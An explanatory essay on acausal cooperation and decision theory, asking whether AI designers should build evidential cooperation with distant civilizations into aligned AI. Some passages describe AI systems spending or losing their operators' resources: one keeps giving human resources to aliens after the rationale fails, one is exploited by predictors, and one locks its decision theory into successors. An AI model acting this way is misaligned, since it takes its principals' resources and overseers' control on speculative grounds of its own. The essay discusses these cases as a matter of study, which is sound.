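# Whether designers should build acausal cooperation into aligned AI

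## Acausal cooperation and the choice designers face

In acausal cooperation, an agent helps others with whom it has no causal contact, because its choice to help is evidence that they help too. The idea comes from decision theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with rational choice. Two agents who reason alike tend to choose alike, even if they can never communicate, and some decision theorists hold that a rational agent should take this into account. Douglas Hofstadter, who popularized the idea in 1983, called it superrationality.

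Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applied the idea to a very large universe. Such a universe probably contains many civilizations that we cannot reach or observe, and some of their members think about such choices much as we do. If so, our decision to give weight to their values would be evidence that they give weight to ours. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

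People today can do very little for distant civilizations, but future AI systems might be able to do a great deal. Lukas Finnveden points out in *Implications of ECL* that future decision-makers will know more about which values exist elsewhere, and they will face immediate decisions about what to do with the universe. If AI systems make those decisions, or advise the people who do, then how designers build them could determine whether acausal cooperation happens. Whether designers should try to bring it about depends in part on a philosophical debate that is half a century old.

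### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the central puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. A woman faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise.

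| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 better off. This is the argument from dominance. Her expected winnings, however, favor taking one box if the predictor is reliable enough. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Given that she takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the million is there, so she can expect $990,000. Given that she takes both, there is a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, so she can expect $11,000.

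Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and the agent's choice cannot change that. A follower of CDT therefore assigns some probability to the box being full and uses the same probability to evaluate both acts. Whatever that probability is, the expected payoff from taking both boxes is $1,000 higher.

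Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what the act reveals about things it does not cause. A follower of EDT takes one box, because learning that she had done so would be excellent news about its contents. With these prizes, EDT favors one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the predictor need be only slightly better than chance.

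Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers get rich. Causal decision theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that the problem is unusual in that it rewards irrationality, since a one-boxer who finds a million in front of her still passes up another $1,000. Philosophers remain divided. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favored two-boxing and 20% one-boxing, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor two-boxing.

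Causal decision theorists can grant that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, because the disposition will cause a favorable forecast. They can still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the person has to choose. An AI's designer is in that person's position, choosing a disposition for a system that will face its problems later. So a designer who accepts causal decision theory may still have good causal reasons to build an AI that one-boxes.

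### Choosing an output or a policy

Many people who reject CDT are not happy with EDT either, and the usual reason is a case known as the smoking lesion. Imagine a world in which smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, so smokers get cancer more often than other people do. Smoking would be bad news about one's health, and on the standard reading a follower of EDT therefore abstains, although abstaining protects nobody. (Some defenders of EDT deny that the theory has this consequence, because a person who already knows of her urge to smoke learns nothing further from acting on it.)

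Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, is meant to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. Its followers treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A good predictor has in effect run the chooser's calculation, so the forecast depends on what that calculation yields. The lesion runs no such calculation, so an FDT agent ignores its correlation with smoking as merely statistical.

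Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, goes further by having agents choose a policy, a full plan of what to do after each possible observation, and judge it by what they knew before observing anything. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, an agent who reasons from what she now knows keeps her money, but an agent who follows UDT pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

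FDT and UDT overlap a good deal. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. According to the same paper, updatelessness makes no difference to what an agent does against her twin when the players choose at the same time and have nothing to observe first. The basic case for acausal cooperation has this form, so one can mostly set aside the dispute over updatelessness there, though it matters again once agents start learning about one another.

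### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. In a simple version, a player who cooperates lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, while defecting changes neither payoff. The players choose once, in separate rooms, and each cares only about her own total.

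| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | +1 / +1 | −1 / +2 |
| Player defects | +2 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

(The player's own payoff comes first in each cell.)

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy in the same situation. A follower of CDT defects, because her choice cannot affect her copy's and defecting leaves her better off by 1 whatever the copy does. Her copy reasons the same way, and both get 0. A follower of EDT treats her own cooperation as conclusive evidence that her copy cooperates too, so she compares +1 for cooperating with 0 for defecting, and cooperates. A follower of FDT also cooperates, because a single calculation will produce both choices. David Lewis observed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction.

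Exact copies are rare, and the more useful question is how much similarity is enough. Write P(C | C) for the probability that the other player cooperates given that one cooperates oneself, and P(C | D) for the probability that she cooperates given that one defects. An EDT agent's expected payoffs are then:

- from cooperating, 2 × P(C | C) − 1
- from defecting, 2 × P(C | D)

Cooperating is better when P(C | C) − P(C | D) is greater than 1/2. In this debate, "correlation" means this difference, which measures how much one's own cooperation raises the probability of the other's. If each player is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Cooperating then yields 0.6 on average and defecting yields 0.4, so an EDT agent cooperates. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 instead, cooperating yields 0.2 and defecting yields 0.6, so the same agent defects. Accepting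 EDT therefore does not commit anyone to cooperating with everyone.

The figure of 1/2 comes from the payoffs chosen here. Oesterheld shows that, in general, cooperating is worthwhile only if the benefit to the other player exceeds what the cooperator gives up divided by the correlation. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the game, a cooperator gives up $1,000 so that her twin gains $1,000,000, so any correlation above one in a thousand is enough. A follower of CDT defects in both versions, even when the correlation is perfect, because correlation gives her no causal influence over the other player's choice.

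FDT's answer is less clear-cut when the players are imperfectly similar. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the dependence between two calculations weakens without vanishing when one is a flawed model of the other. But an FDT agent counts only that dependence, not correlation from other sources, so although her threshold has the same form as the EDT agent's, the number she compares with it may be smaller.

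It is hard to say how fast correlation falls as players become less alike. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, 2024) describes a scale from a near-copy wearing shoes of a different color, through an identical twin and a randomly chosen human, to a randomly chosen intelligent being, which may be artificial. Nearly everyone drawn to acausal cooperation would cooperate with the near-copy, but few would claim to know whether to cooperate with the randomly chosen intelligent being.

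### From one twin to a large universe

Hofstadter's own experiment shows what changes when the number of players grows. In Oesterheld's simplified account, twenty people receive the same letter. Each can send back a C, which gives every other participant $2, or a D, which gives the sender $5. If all send C, each gets $38, and if all send D, each gets $5. For an EDT agent the required correlation with each of the other nineteen is 5/38, or about 0.13, far below 1/2, because her choice is evidence about nineteen people at once. (When Hofstadter tried his version on friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Some of the cooperators gave reasons that had nothing to do with superrationality.)

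This reasoning rarely has much force on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choice provides. Oesterheld gives the example of a postal worker who has read the replies to years of earlier games and learned to predict new ones almost perfectly. Once the postal worker tells a player that eighteen of the nineteen others will defect, the player's own choice provides almost no further evidence about what the others will do. Distant civilizations are different because no report from them will ever arrive.

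Oesterheld's argument for cooperating with distant agents starts from how many of them there may be. Space may well be infinite, and other respected theories, such as eternal inflation and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, also imply a vast number of inhabited places. With enough agents, the argument needs only a slight correlation between each agent's choice and one's own. If a billion agents are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate given that one cooperates, the expected number of cooperators rises by ten million. Agents whose choices are uncorrelated with one's own only slightly weaken the argument, even if they are far more numerous.

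Those agents must also want different things, or they would have nothing to exchange. Oesterheld argues that decision theories concern how to reach goals, whatever the goals are, so agents with very different values can settle on the same theory and reason alike about whether to cooperate. In his example, twenty pure sadists playing a donation game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else.

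The agents must also care about what happens far away, as they do if suffering, happiness, beauty or knowledge matters to them wherever it occurs. Someone who cares only about her own experiences or her own planet has nothing to gain from kindness in another galaxy. Oesterheld adds that the participants must be able to form some idea of what the others value and have some power to promote it, and that everyone must be better off if all of them do so.

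Oesterheld illustrates where the gains would come from with an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or build a flourishing society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with broader concerns. Elsewhere, an agent who loves art lives in a world already full of it, where a great deal of suffering would be easy to relieve. If each agent works on what the other values, both get more of what they themselves value than if each had pursued only their own goals.

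Agents can cooperate acausally without contact, even if none of them can repay the one who helped her. Nguyen and Aldred describe three agents in a ring. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. No pair can strike a bargain, because only one of the two can help the other. But if all three reason alike and each sees her choice as "keep or give", then A's giving is evidence that C gives too, and A can expect $7 instead of $1.

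ECL also doesn't require verification. In ordinary cooperation, pretending to cooperate can benefit an agent as much as cooperating, so much effort goes into monitoring and punishment. In ECL, an agent who only pretends has evidence that the agents most like her are only pretending too. The lack of verification also separates ECL from acausal trade, a related idea in which agents model one another in detail, perhaps by reading each other's source code, and cooperate only with those whose cooperation they can confirm. As Lukas Gloor explains in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, ECL doesn't require agents to simulate one another, because an agent's own decision already serves as the prediction of what similar reasoners will do.

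If every step holds, an agent has a reason to give the values of other cooperating agents some weight in its decisions. Oesterheld's full proposal is that every participant should adopt the same compromise, a weighted sum of all the participants' values, and pursue it in their own part of the universe. A more modest version is to help other value systems whenever doing so takes few resources and benefits them greatly.

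Several steps in the argument are open to doubt. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suspects that agents correlate mainly with those who already share their values, which would leave little to trade. Even people who accept the argument in principle disagree about how large the correlations and the gains are.

The earlier concession about dispositions does not give a designer who accepts CDT a reason to build in acausal cooperation. Training an AI to one-box can cause a later predictor to fill the box, but training it to help distant civilizations has no effect on those civilizations, because their members did not come from the AI and will never model it. Oesterheld allows one partial exception. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, a commitment made now carries over into the branches that split off later, so a causal decision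 theorist could have reason for a weaker form of cooperation among those branches.

### Why an aligned AI could go either way

An aligned AI could still get acausal cooperation wrong, just as a devoted human assistant can sincerely try to help and be mistaken. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This deliberately narrow definition covers what the AI is trying to do, and leaves open whether the AI correctly works out what that requires.

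Suppose two AI systems serve the same people and have the same understanding of what those people value, including a concern for happiness and suffering wherever they occur, but one reasons by EDT and the other by CDT. Both face the game above on a cosmic scale. For each unit of resources an AI gives up, a distant civilization's values gain twice as much, and the correlation with that civilization's own AI is 0.6. The EDT system gives, because its giving is evidence that the distant AI gives too, which makes the expected outcome better for human values. The CDT system keeps its resources, because its choice can't affect what the distant AI does and keeping them does more for human values. Each system would see the other as loyal to the people it serves but seriously mistaken about how to promote their values.

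Asking the operators what they want may not resolve the question, since most people have never considered it. The operators may also, on reflection, care only about what happens within reach of Earth, in which case an aligned EDT system has no more reason to cooperate with distant aliens than a CDT system.

Alignment still matters when an AI is willing to cooperate. In Oesterheld's compromise, the weights depend on the participants' values, so an AI that values paperclips adds weight to paperclips. Designers who want human values to count beyond Earth still have to give the AI those values.

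### What a designer can set

A cooperative disposition is a settled tendency of an AI to cooperate acausally, whatever that tendency rests on. Designers have several ways to produce one or prevent one:

- They can aim for a particular decision theory. Oesterheld prefers this route, because an AI that reasons well could work out the terms of cooperation for itself, and could drop the policy if it found that there was nobody out there. He does not have in mind a theory written into the code. Choices about an AI's architecture could bring one about.
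- They can give the AI cooperative values, so that it cares directly about what other civilizations want. This works whatever the AI's decision theory, but if the argument for ECL is wrong, the AI goes on spending human resources on aliens for nothing.
- They can impose a rule, such as helping other value systems when the cost is small. A rule can equally forbid such cooperation, or forbid the AI to reason about it.
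- They can specify a procedure for reflection and let the answer come out of that. In the meantime the AI would need something simpler to run on. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), considers an interim decision theory that ignores esoteric considerations and gives way to a better one when certain conditions hold.
- They can set nothing, and take whatever disposition ordinary training happens to produce.

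The last option is less neutral than it sounds. In *Acausal safety: fund a team to do research and interventions*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen note that AI companies give decision theory little thought by default and might train their systems towards CDT without noticing. They also worry about lock-in, where later reflection does not undo an early choice about an AI's reasoning or values. An agent inclined to CDT will want its successors to be inclined to CDT too, and greater intelligence won't necessarily change that inclination.

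There are four positions on which of these a designer should choose. Some people, including Nguyen and Aldred, would build cooperation in. They think the possible gains are large enough, and the risk of lock-in real enough, that designers should act before advanced AI arrives. Others would leave the choice to the AI's reflection, because they think a capable aligned system will understand decision theory better than its makers do. Christiano argues in *Indirect decision theory* that people can delegate the subject to such a system. A third group would defer to humans' extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had reflected longer. In Bostrom's version, the AI uses whichever decision theory we would have chosen for it after long thought. The fourth position is to keep acausal cooperation out, for instance by training systems towards CDT so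 that they are easier to control. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen expect that some companies may do this.

Some people hold views from more than one camp. Finnveden would leave most of these questions to wiser future decision-makers, but suggests it might be good to stop early AI systems from thinking about them at all until both the systems and their makers are more competent.

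## The case for building it in

Most people who would build acausal cooperation into AI don't claim to know what distant civilizations want, but they expect AI systems to be much better than we are at finding out. Oesterheld says our descendants in general will be smarter than us, and so better at working out how to benefit cooperators elsewhere in the universe, if they want to. He thinks someone persuaded by ECL could do many useful things today, such as promoting moral reflection or helping rival groups on Earth cooperate. But he suggests that the most important may be to ensure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory.

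Part of the appeal is that influencing others can achieve more than cooperating alone. Oesterheld notes that a person who persuades two others to cooperate has already done twice as much as she would have done by herself. But persuasion has limited reach because most people won't think about anything this speculative. Building cooperation into an AI that came to control much of a civilization's resources would achieve as much as persuading a great many people.

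### Which AI to build

Ordinary alignment work would already do distant civilizations some good, because human values probably overlap with those of other evolved beings, and an AI that promotes ours would also promote some of theirs. Oesterheld doubts that this is enough. He imagines a civilization of happy, law-abiding, artistic aliens who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent aliens every year. He suspects that many of the humans who care about distant aliens would also care about the victims, and would think much less of the civilization for it. Distant cooperators might judge our civilization the same way if we keep treating animals as we do now.

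One remedy would be to make the compromise itself the AI's goal. Designers could approximate this by giving the AI a wider variety of values, or more concern for things that matter everywhere. They could also have the AI identify the cooperators in its model of the world, extract their values and combine them. Oesterheld thinks this would be about as hard to specify as extracting human values. But he doubts that most people would accept such a goal, and the AI would keep pursuing it even if ECL turned out to be wrong.

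Oesterheld therefore prefers an AI that reaches the compromise by its own reasoning, and he prioritizes its decision theory over other things designers might adjust. An AI could also fail to cooperate because it can't infer that unobservable universes exist, because the idea never occurs to it or, much more plausibly, because it doesn't care what happens so far away, but he thinks these would all be harder to influence. Few people work on influencing an AI's decision theory in this way, and the gains could be large, so he can imagine such work being among the most effective that altruists have considered.

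Designers would still have to get the values right. Suppose a thousand equally powerful civilizations join the compromise. Each civilization's values then determine a thousandth of what happens in each of a thousand places, so a civilization that gives its AI the wrong values loses as much influence as it would have lost without the compromise.

In case designers fail at this, Oesterheld suggests that they prepare backup values that lend themselves to compromise ("porous" values, a term he takes from Bostrom), since an AI with unintended values might still trade with other civilizations. An AI that wanted only a fixed number of paperclips, for instance, would have plenty of resources left over for others. Cooperative values could also be a fallback for an AI that turned out to reason by CDT. Such an AI would see no reason to help distant civilizations in the hope that they were helping us,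 but it would help them anyway if it cared directly about what they want.

In 2024, Nguyen and Aldred made the broader recommendation that if people build highly capable AI at all, it may be important to make it cooperative toward other value systems, whether or not it is aligned. Designers wouldn't have to know who else is cooperating or exactly what those others value, because a cooperative AI would probably benefit many of them. The others wouldn't have to be designing AI either. Nguyen and Aldred describe the decision abstractly, as whether to commit to acting cooperatively toward others who reason this way. Beings in quite different circumstances can face that decision, so a designer's choice could be evidence about theirs.

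This work could pay off even if alignment fails, because it also covers misaligned AI. A misaligned AI with a cooperative disposition would do little for people on Earth, but it might benefit distant agents who share some of our values. This assumes that designers who had lost control of an AI's values could still have shaped how it makes decisions, which is far from obvious.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

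In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Nick Bostrom (2024) reaches a similar recommendation without relying on similarity between reasoners. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced alien civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Its members may have settled on common norms, as people do in clubs and countries. If so, we have reason to build a superintelligence that respects those norms and becomes a "good cosmic citizen".

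Some reasons are prudential. The host might predict how we will act and adjust what it does in places we care about, or our own AI might one day encounter it. Other reasons are moral. Bostrom compares us to a traveler in a shared sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open. She may have a moral reason to leave it open even if she is strong enough to insist on closing it. The host may also know more about morality than we do, since it knows more about nearly everything else.

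Bostrom thinks the host would plausibly care less about a new AI's particular goals than about how cooperative it is. Its cooperativeness might depend partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily limited resources can satisfy its goals. Human values do well on the second count, because most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to follow cosmic norms without its designers' help insofar as the reasons for following them are prudential. Insofar as the reasons are moral, it may comply only if it has moral motives. He adds that some of the prudential reasons might depend on uncertainty, and that a better-informed successor could lose them. For example, people who don't yet know whether they will be strong or weak have a selfish reason to agree to fair rules, but the strong may lose that reason once they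 find out.

Something similar can happen in ECL. In Oesterheld's story, a postal worker tells a player that nearly everyone else will defect. The others had heard similar reports and defected because of them. If they had all committed beforehand to cooperate whatever the postal worker said, his prediction could not have been self-fulfilling. Oesterheld warns that even researching whether a compromise benefits you can do harm if you haven't committed to it first. An AI that could estimate which values are common in the universe might learn that its side would do better outside the compromise, and drop out. If similar AIs elsewhere did the same, little cooperation would be left.

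This is a reason for designers to act before an AI learns too much. But it is in some tension with one advantage Oesterheld sees in letting the AI reason for itself, which is that the AI could stop cooperating if it found that nobody else existed. Designers would need to build an AI that keeps cooperating after it learns that the bargain is a bad one, but stops if it learns that there is no one to bargain with.

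### What a causal AI could lose

Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen make the most practical version of the case in their Manifund proposal. They write that an aligned AI that handles acausal interactions badly could lose all of humanity's resources, while one that handles them well could multiply the value humanity creates. They worry most about AI systems inclined toward causal decision theory, which others could exploit and which would miss chances to cooperate.

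*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, a paper by Oesterheld and Vince Conitzer in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, supports the worry about exploitation. Suppose a seller offers a customer two sealed boxes at $1 each and lets her buy at most one. He has already predicted her choice, with 75% accuracy, and put $3 in each box that he expected her not to buy. He can't have expected her to buy both, so at least one box holds $3, and she must consider one of them at least 50% likely to be full. If she follows CDT, she treats that probability as unaffected by her choice, so the box seems to be worth at least $1.50 and she buys it. But because the seller's predictions are 75% accurate, the box she buys has only a 25% chance of holding $3, and she loses $0.25 on average.

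But the seller is right three times out of four, so the box she buys is full only a quarter of the time. She pays $1 and gets back 75 cents on average, and she will make the same purchase again tomorrow. A follower of EDT expects any box she buys to be worth 75 cents, so she doesn't buy one.

Anyone who can run a copy of an AI can predict it fairly well, so AI systems may meet such sellers more often than people do. If an AI is loyal to its users but hands their resources to whoever can predict it, its loyalty is of little use to them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen call such a system "effectively unaligned". A causal reasoner can partly defend herself, because if she sees the seller coming before he makes his prediction, she has a causal reason to bind herself to refuse. She is still vulnerable if he has already made it.

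According to the proposal, CDT also makes AI systems worse at cooperating with agents they can affect. A company may run many copies of one model, so situations like the twin prisoner's dilemma, which people rarely face, could become routine. Copies that follow CDT would do badly in them.

### Why the work might not wait

A supporter of ECL could accept all of this and still expect wiser people, helped by better AI, to deal with it later. The Manifund proposal says that might be too late. One reason is the risk of lock-in, since an AI inclined to CDT would want its successors to be inclined to CDT too.

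People could also pass the inclination on. Most people know little about decision theory and have no firm views on it, and a language model is much easier to consult than an expert. Early AI systems might therefore shape what humanity comes to believe about it, and people who picked up causal views from one generation of models might build them into the next. A model could spread the same habits of thought through its advice on ordinary problems, even if nobody mentioned decision theory.

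A model could come to favor causal decision theory (CDT) for no good reason in several ways. Models learn from traditional game theory and other fields that take CDT for granted. According to the proposal, most multi-agent reinforcement learning also leads to CDT-like behavior. Academic support for CDT could also sway a model, though the authors concede that this would not be a bad reason.

Their remaining argument has held up less well. They expected acausal interactions to begin while AI systems were still poor at decision theory, as they said systems at the time were. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of 407 questions on the subject correctly. The questions come from DTBench, the team's own benchmark, and test how well models reason about predictions of their own behavior and about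 dealings with near-copies.

Models now do well enough on textbook problems that incompetence there is no longer much of a reason for urgency. The argument from lock-in still applies, because a model can understand every theory and favor one for bad reasons. Models also remain weaker at judging open-ended arguments, which is closer to what reflection on decision theory would require. The best model scored 73.6 in August 2026 on an index that combines DTBench with tests of consistency and of judging arguments. The team then estimated the practical ceiling at about 91.

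### What the project would do

The Manifund proposal does not recommend writing a decision theory into AI systems. It is more concerned about CDT than about its rivals, but says that most of its concerns about lock-in apply to other theories too. It aims for a future in which humans and AI systems can think carefully about the question without having already locked in a naive answer. This is close to the view that the choice should be left to reflection, and differs mainly in holding that someone has to act now for that reflection to be any good.

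When the researchers wrote the proposal, they were already working on two projects. One aimed to make language models better at reasoning about questions with no checkable answer, such as those in philosophy. The other was a theoretical study of how agents make decisions once they have learned to cooperate with agents similar to themselves. The researchers hoped to later run experiments on how decision-theoretic attitudes spread within a model. One experiment would change a model's stated opinions about decision theory and check whether its choices in particular problems change too. Another would train models by having them play games such as the prisoner's dilemma against themselves, which should teach them to act as CDT recommends in those games, and then check whether their stated opinions had moved toward CDT.

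If the team found interventions that work, it would offer them to AI companies as ready-to-use system prompts, datasets, or instructions for the people who rate a model's answers during training. It could also publish examples of good decision-theoretic reasoning for future models to learn from, which wouldn't need any company's agreement. Some of this would look like common sense. For example, a model that advises many people could account for the effect of every copy giving the same advice. If every copy recommended the same quiet beach, the beach would get crowded.

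The proposal lists other directions that the team might take. It could help to keep aligned AI systems from learning or revealing harmful information about acausal interactions. It could try to make porous values more likely in misaligned ones. It could also work on surrogate goals, a way of limiting the damage when AI systems come into conflict. The authors even think their plans could coexist with a company's decision to train some systems toward CDT so as to control them more easily, as long as the company does this carefully and only to particular systems. (One of the project's own funders was unsure whether progress would do more good than harm.)

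The team has since focused on improving how models reason about philosophical questions. Nguyen explains in a later update on the Manifund page that many of their most promising plans involve doing the research with AI assistants, so they want assistants that are good at philosophical argument as early as possible. Nguyen still describes the goal as making AI systems reason safely about decision theory and acausal interactions. Hardly anyone else works on this. The Center on Long-Term Risk produced some of the research on ECL, but according to its *Overview* of that research, the topic is not currently one of its priorities.

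### The Evidentialist's Wager

So far the case has assumed that CDT is probably wrong, or at least that agents who follow it would do badly. Many decision theorists disagree. But a designer who thinks CDT is probably right may still have a reason to build an AI that acts on EDT, if she has some doubt and the stakes are much higher if EDT is right. MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld and colleagues develop this argument in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021).

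Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prizes are doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A holds one dose. Box B holds ten doses if the predictor forecast that the chooser would take B alone, and none otherwise. The chooser is an altruist, each dose saves a life, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

Under EDT, taking only box B has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives, so one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both boxes always saves exactly one more life. Suppose the altruist is 1% confident in EDT and 99% confident in CDT. If she weights the difference in lives under each theory by her confidence in it, the advantage of one-boxing is 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and the advantage of two-boxing is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she should take both boxes.

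In a large universe, however, many others will face similar choices, and she cares about the lives they save too. If she follows EDT, her one-boxing is evidence that they also one-box. They make no difference under CDT, since she can't affect what they do. If her one-boxing raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by just one percentage point, each adds 1% of 8.8 lives to what is at stake under EDT.

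| Others facing the same choice | Lives at stake for EDT | Weighted by 1% | Lives at stake for CDT, weighted by 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 0.088 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 52.8 | 0.528 | 0.99 |
| 1,025 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 8,808.8 | 88.088 | 0.99 |

The two sides balance at 1,025 people, so with any more she should take one box, even though she is 99% sure that CDT is right. MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative, given estimates that Earth alone could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. The argument works equally well for FDT, so a designer needn't decide which alternative to CDT is best.

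Designers could apply the Wager by building either an AI that acts on EDT or one that remains uncertain and weighs the stakes for itself. The second option would be enough only if the AI kept some confidence in EDT, and a model trained firmly toward CDT might not.

The Wager is an argument for acting on EDT, and EDT favors cooperation with distant civilizations only if the correlations and the gains are large enough. In one of the paper's examples, most of the other choosers tend to do the opposite of what the altruist does. EDT would then favor taking both boxes, and so would the Wager. MacAskill and colleagues think this case is unlikely, because she would need a special reason to believe she is so unusual.

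### Comparing the stakes

The argument also assumes that people should hedge when they are unsure which decision theory is right. MacAskill and colleagues defend this with two Newcomb cases in which the predictor is equally good. In the first, box A holds a stick of gum and box B may hold a million doses of a cure. Most people would take only box B, because it seems foolish to risk a million lives for some gum. In the second, box A holds a million doses for certain, and box B holds either nothing or a million doses and the gum. Here taking both boxes seems right. EDT recommends taking one box in both cases, and CDT recommends taking two. Anyone who wants to take one box in the first case and two in the second therefore seems to be considering how much is at stake according to each theory.

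A critic might object that the stakes under two theories can't be compared. This is a serious problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Someone might split her confidence between a theory on which only consequences matter and one that forbids killing an innocent person to save five others, and neither theory provides a way to compare the importance of their verdicts. MacAskill and colleagues answer that decision theories are easier to compare, because EDT and CDT can assign the same value to every outcome and differ only in which probabilities they use. A life saved is worth the same on both, so one can count the stakes for each in lives.

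The critic can reply that this choice of scale unfairly favors one side. Compare two views of how well off a population is, one based on total welfare and the other on average welfare. Suppose we fix the scale so that they agree in a world with one person. In a world with a billion people, giving everyone a little more welfare is then a billion times more important on the total view than on the average view, so the total view always outweighs the average view. Perhaps the Wager favors EDT in the same way.

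The common scale doesn't by itself guarantee that EDT has more at stake, and the paper gives a case in which it favors CDT. A donor can take $10,000 for charity for certain, and a second box may hold another $20,000. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as she does, and gives to a cause that undoes her good work dollar for dollar. According to CDT, taking both boxes is better by $10,000. According to EDT, taking one box would be better by $9,600 without the twin, but the twin cancels half of that, leaving $4,800. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are very rare, and in practice EDT's recommendation would nearly always prevail. That is because the universe contains so many similar choosers, so a critic of the result has to dispute that claim rather than the scale.

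A person who is unsure which decision theory is right needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty, but she can be unsure about the rule too. One candidate rule is to follow the theory she finds most likely. A designer who accepted that rule would ignore the Wager, and one who gave the rule some weight would need another rule to decide how much. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and leave it open, assuming that it has some solution. They conclude only that if people should hedge, altruists should generally act on EDT.

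### When tiny credences decide

The Wager can also seem to prove too much. At a confidence in EDT of one in a million, the same calculation requires about 11.4 million similar choosers instead of 1,025, which is still a small number for a large universe. If the universe is infinite, any confidence above zero may be enough. MacAskill and colleagues get this result by considering larger and larger regions around the chooser. The stakes for EDT keep growing with the region, while the stakes for CDT stay the same. Even a designer who was almost certain of CDT would then have to act against it.

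The infinite version of the Wager is the easier one to resist. In an infinite universe, the choosers who resemble our altruist save infinitely many lives whether they take one box or two, so it isn't clear that either outcome is better. Comparing the outcomes over ever larger regions avoids this problem, but it conflicts with the very plausible principle that a world is better if it contains the same people, nobody is worse off and somebody is better off. The philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that if we keep this principle and some other plausible assumptions, we must accept that many infinite worlds can't be ranked at all. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that anyone who wants to avoid this result will probably have to accept a view on which the Wager works.

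The finite version allows tiny credences in EDT but doesn't need them. "The Evidentialist's Wager" points out that intelligent and well-informed people defend EDT, so nobody should be anywhere near certain that they are wrong. A designer could decide to ignore any theory she considers less than one in a thousand likely to be true. That would stop wildly improbable theories from driving her decisions, but after following the debate she could hardly rate EDT that low.

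## The case for leaving it to the AI's reflection

The Wager assumes that a designer must act on whatever she now believes about decision theory. Some people who take acausal cooperation seriously would rather she didn't, because they expect a capable aligned AI to understand the subject better than its makers do, and they worry that building a theory in now could make a mistake permanent. On Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about AI alignment, Paul Christiano writes, "Really, I'd like to leave these questions up to an AI." He thinks an AI should be able to do whatever work he would do to answer them, at least as well as he could.

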